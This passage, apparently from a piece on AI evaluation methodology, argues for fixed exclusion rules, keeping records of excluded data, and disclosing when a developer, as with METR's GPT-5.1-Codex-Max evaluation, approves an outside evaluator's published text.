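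Without a formal gate, however, people can drop unwelcome results, possibly without a record. A gate with rules fixed beforehand makes this harder, especially if excluded data are kept, along with the reason and the name of whoever excluded them. Publishing the result under each defensible rule, as METR did, lets readers see how much the result depends on the choice of rule. These protections are weaker when the developer controls what an outside evaluator may publish. The evaluator can at least disclose the arrangement, as METR did for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so that readers know the developer approved the text.
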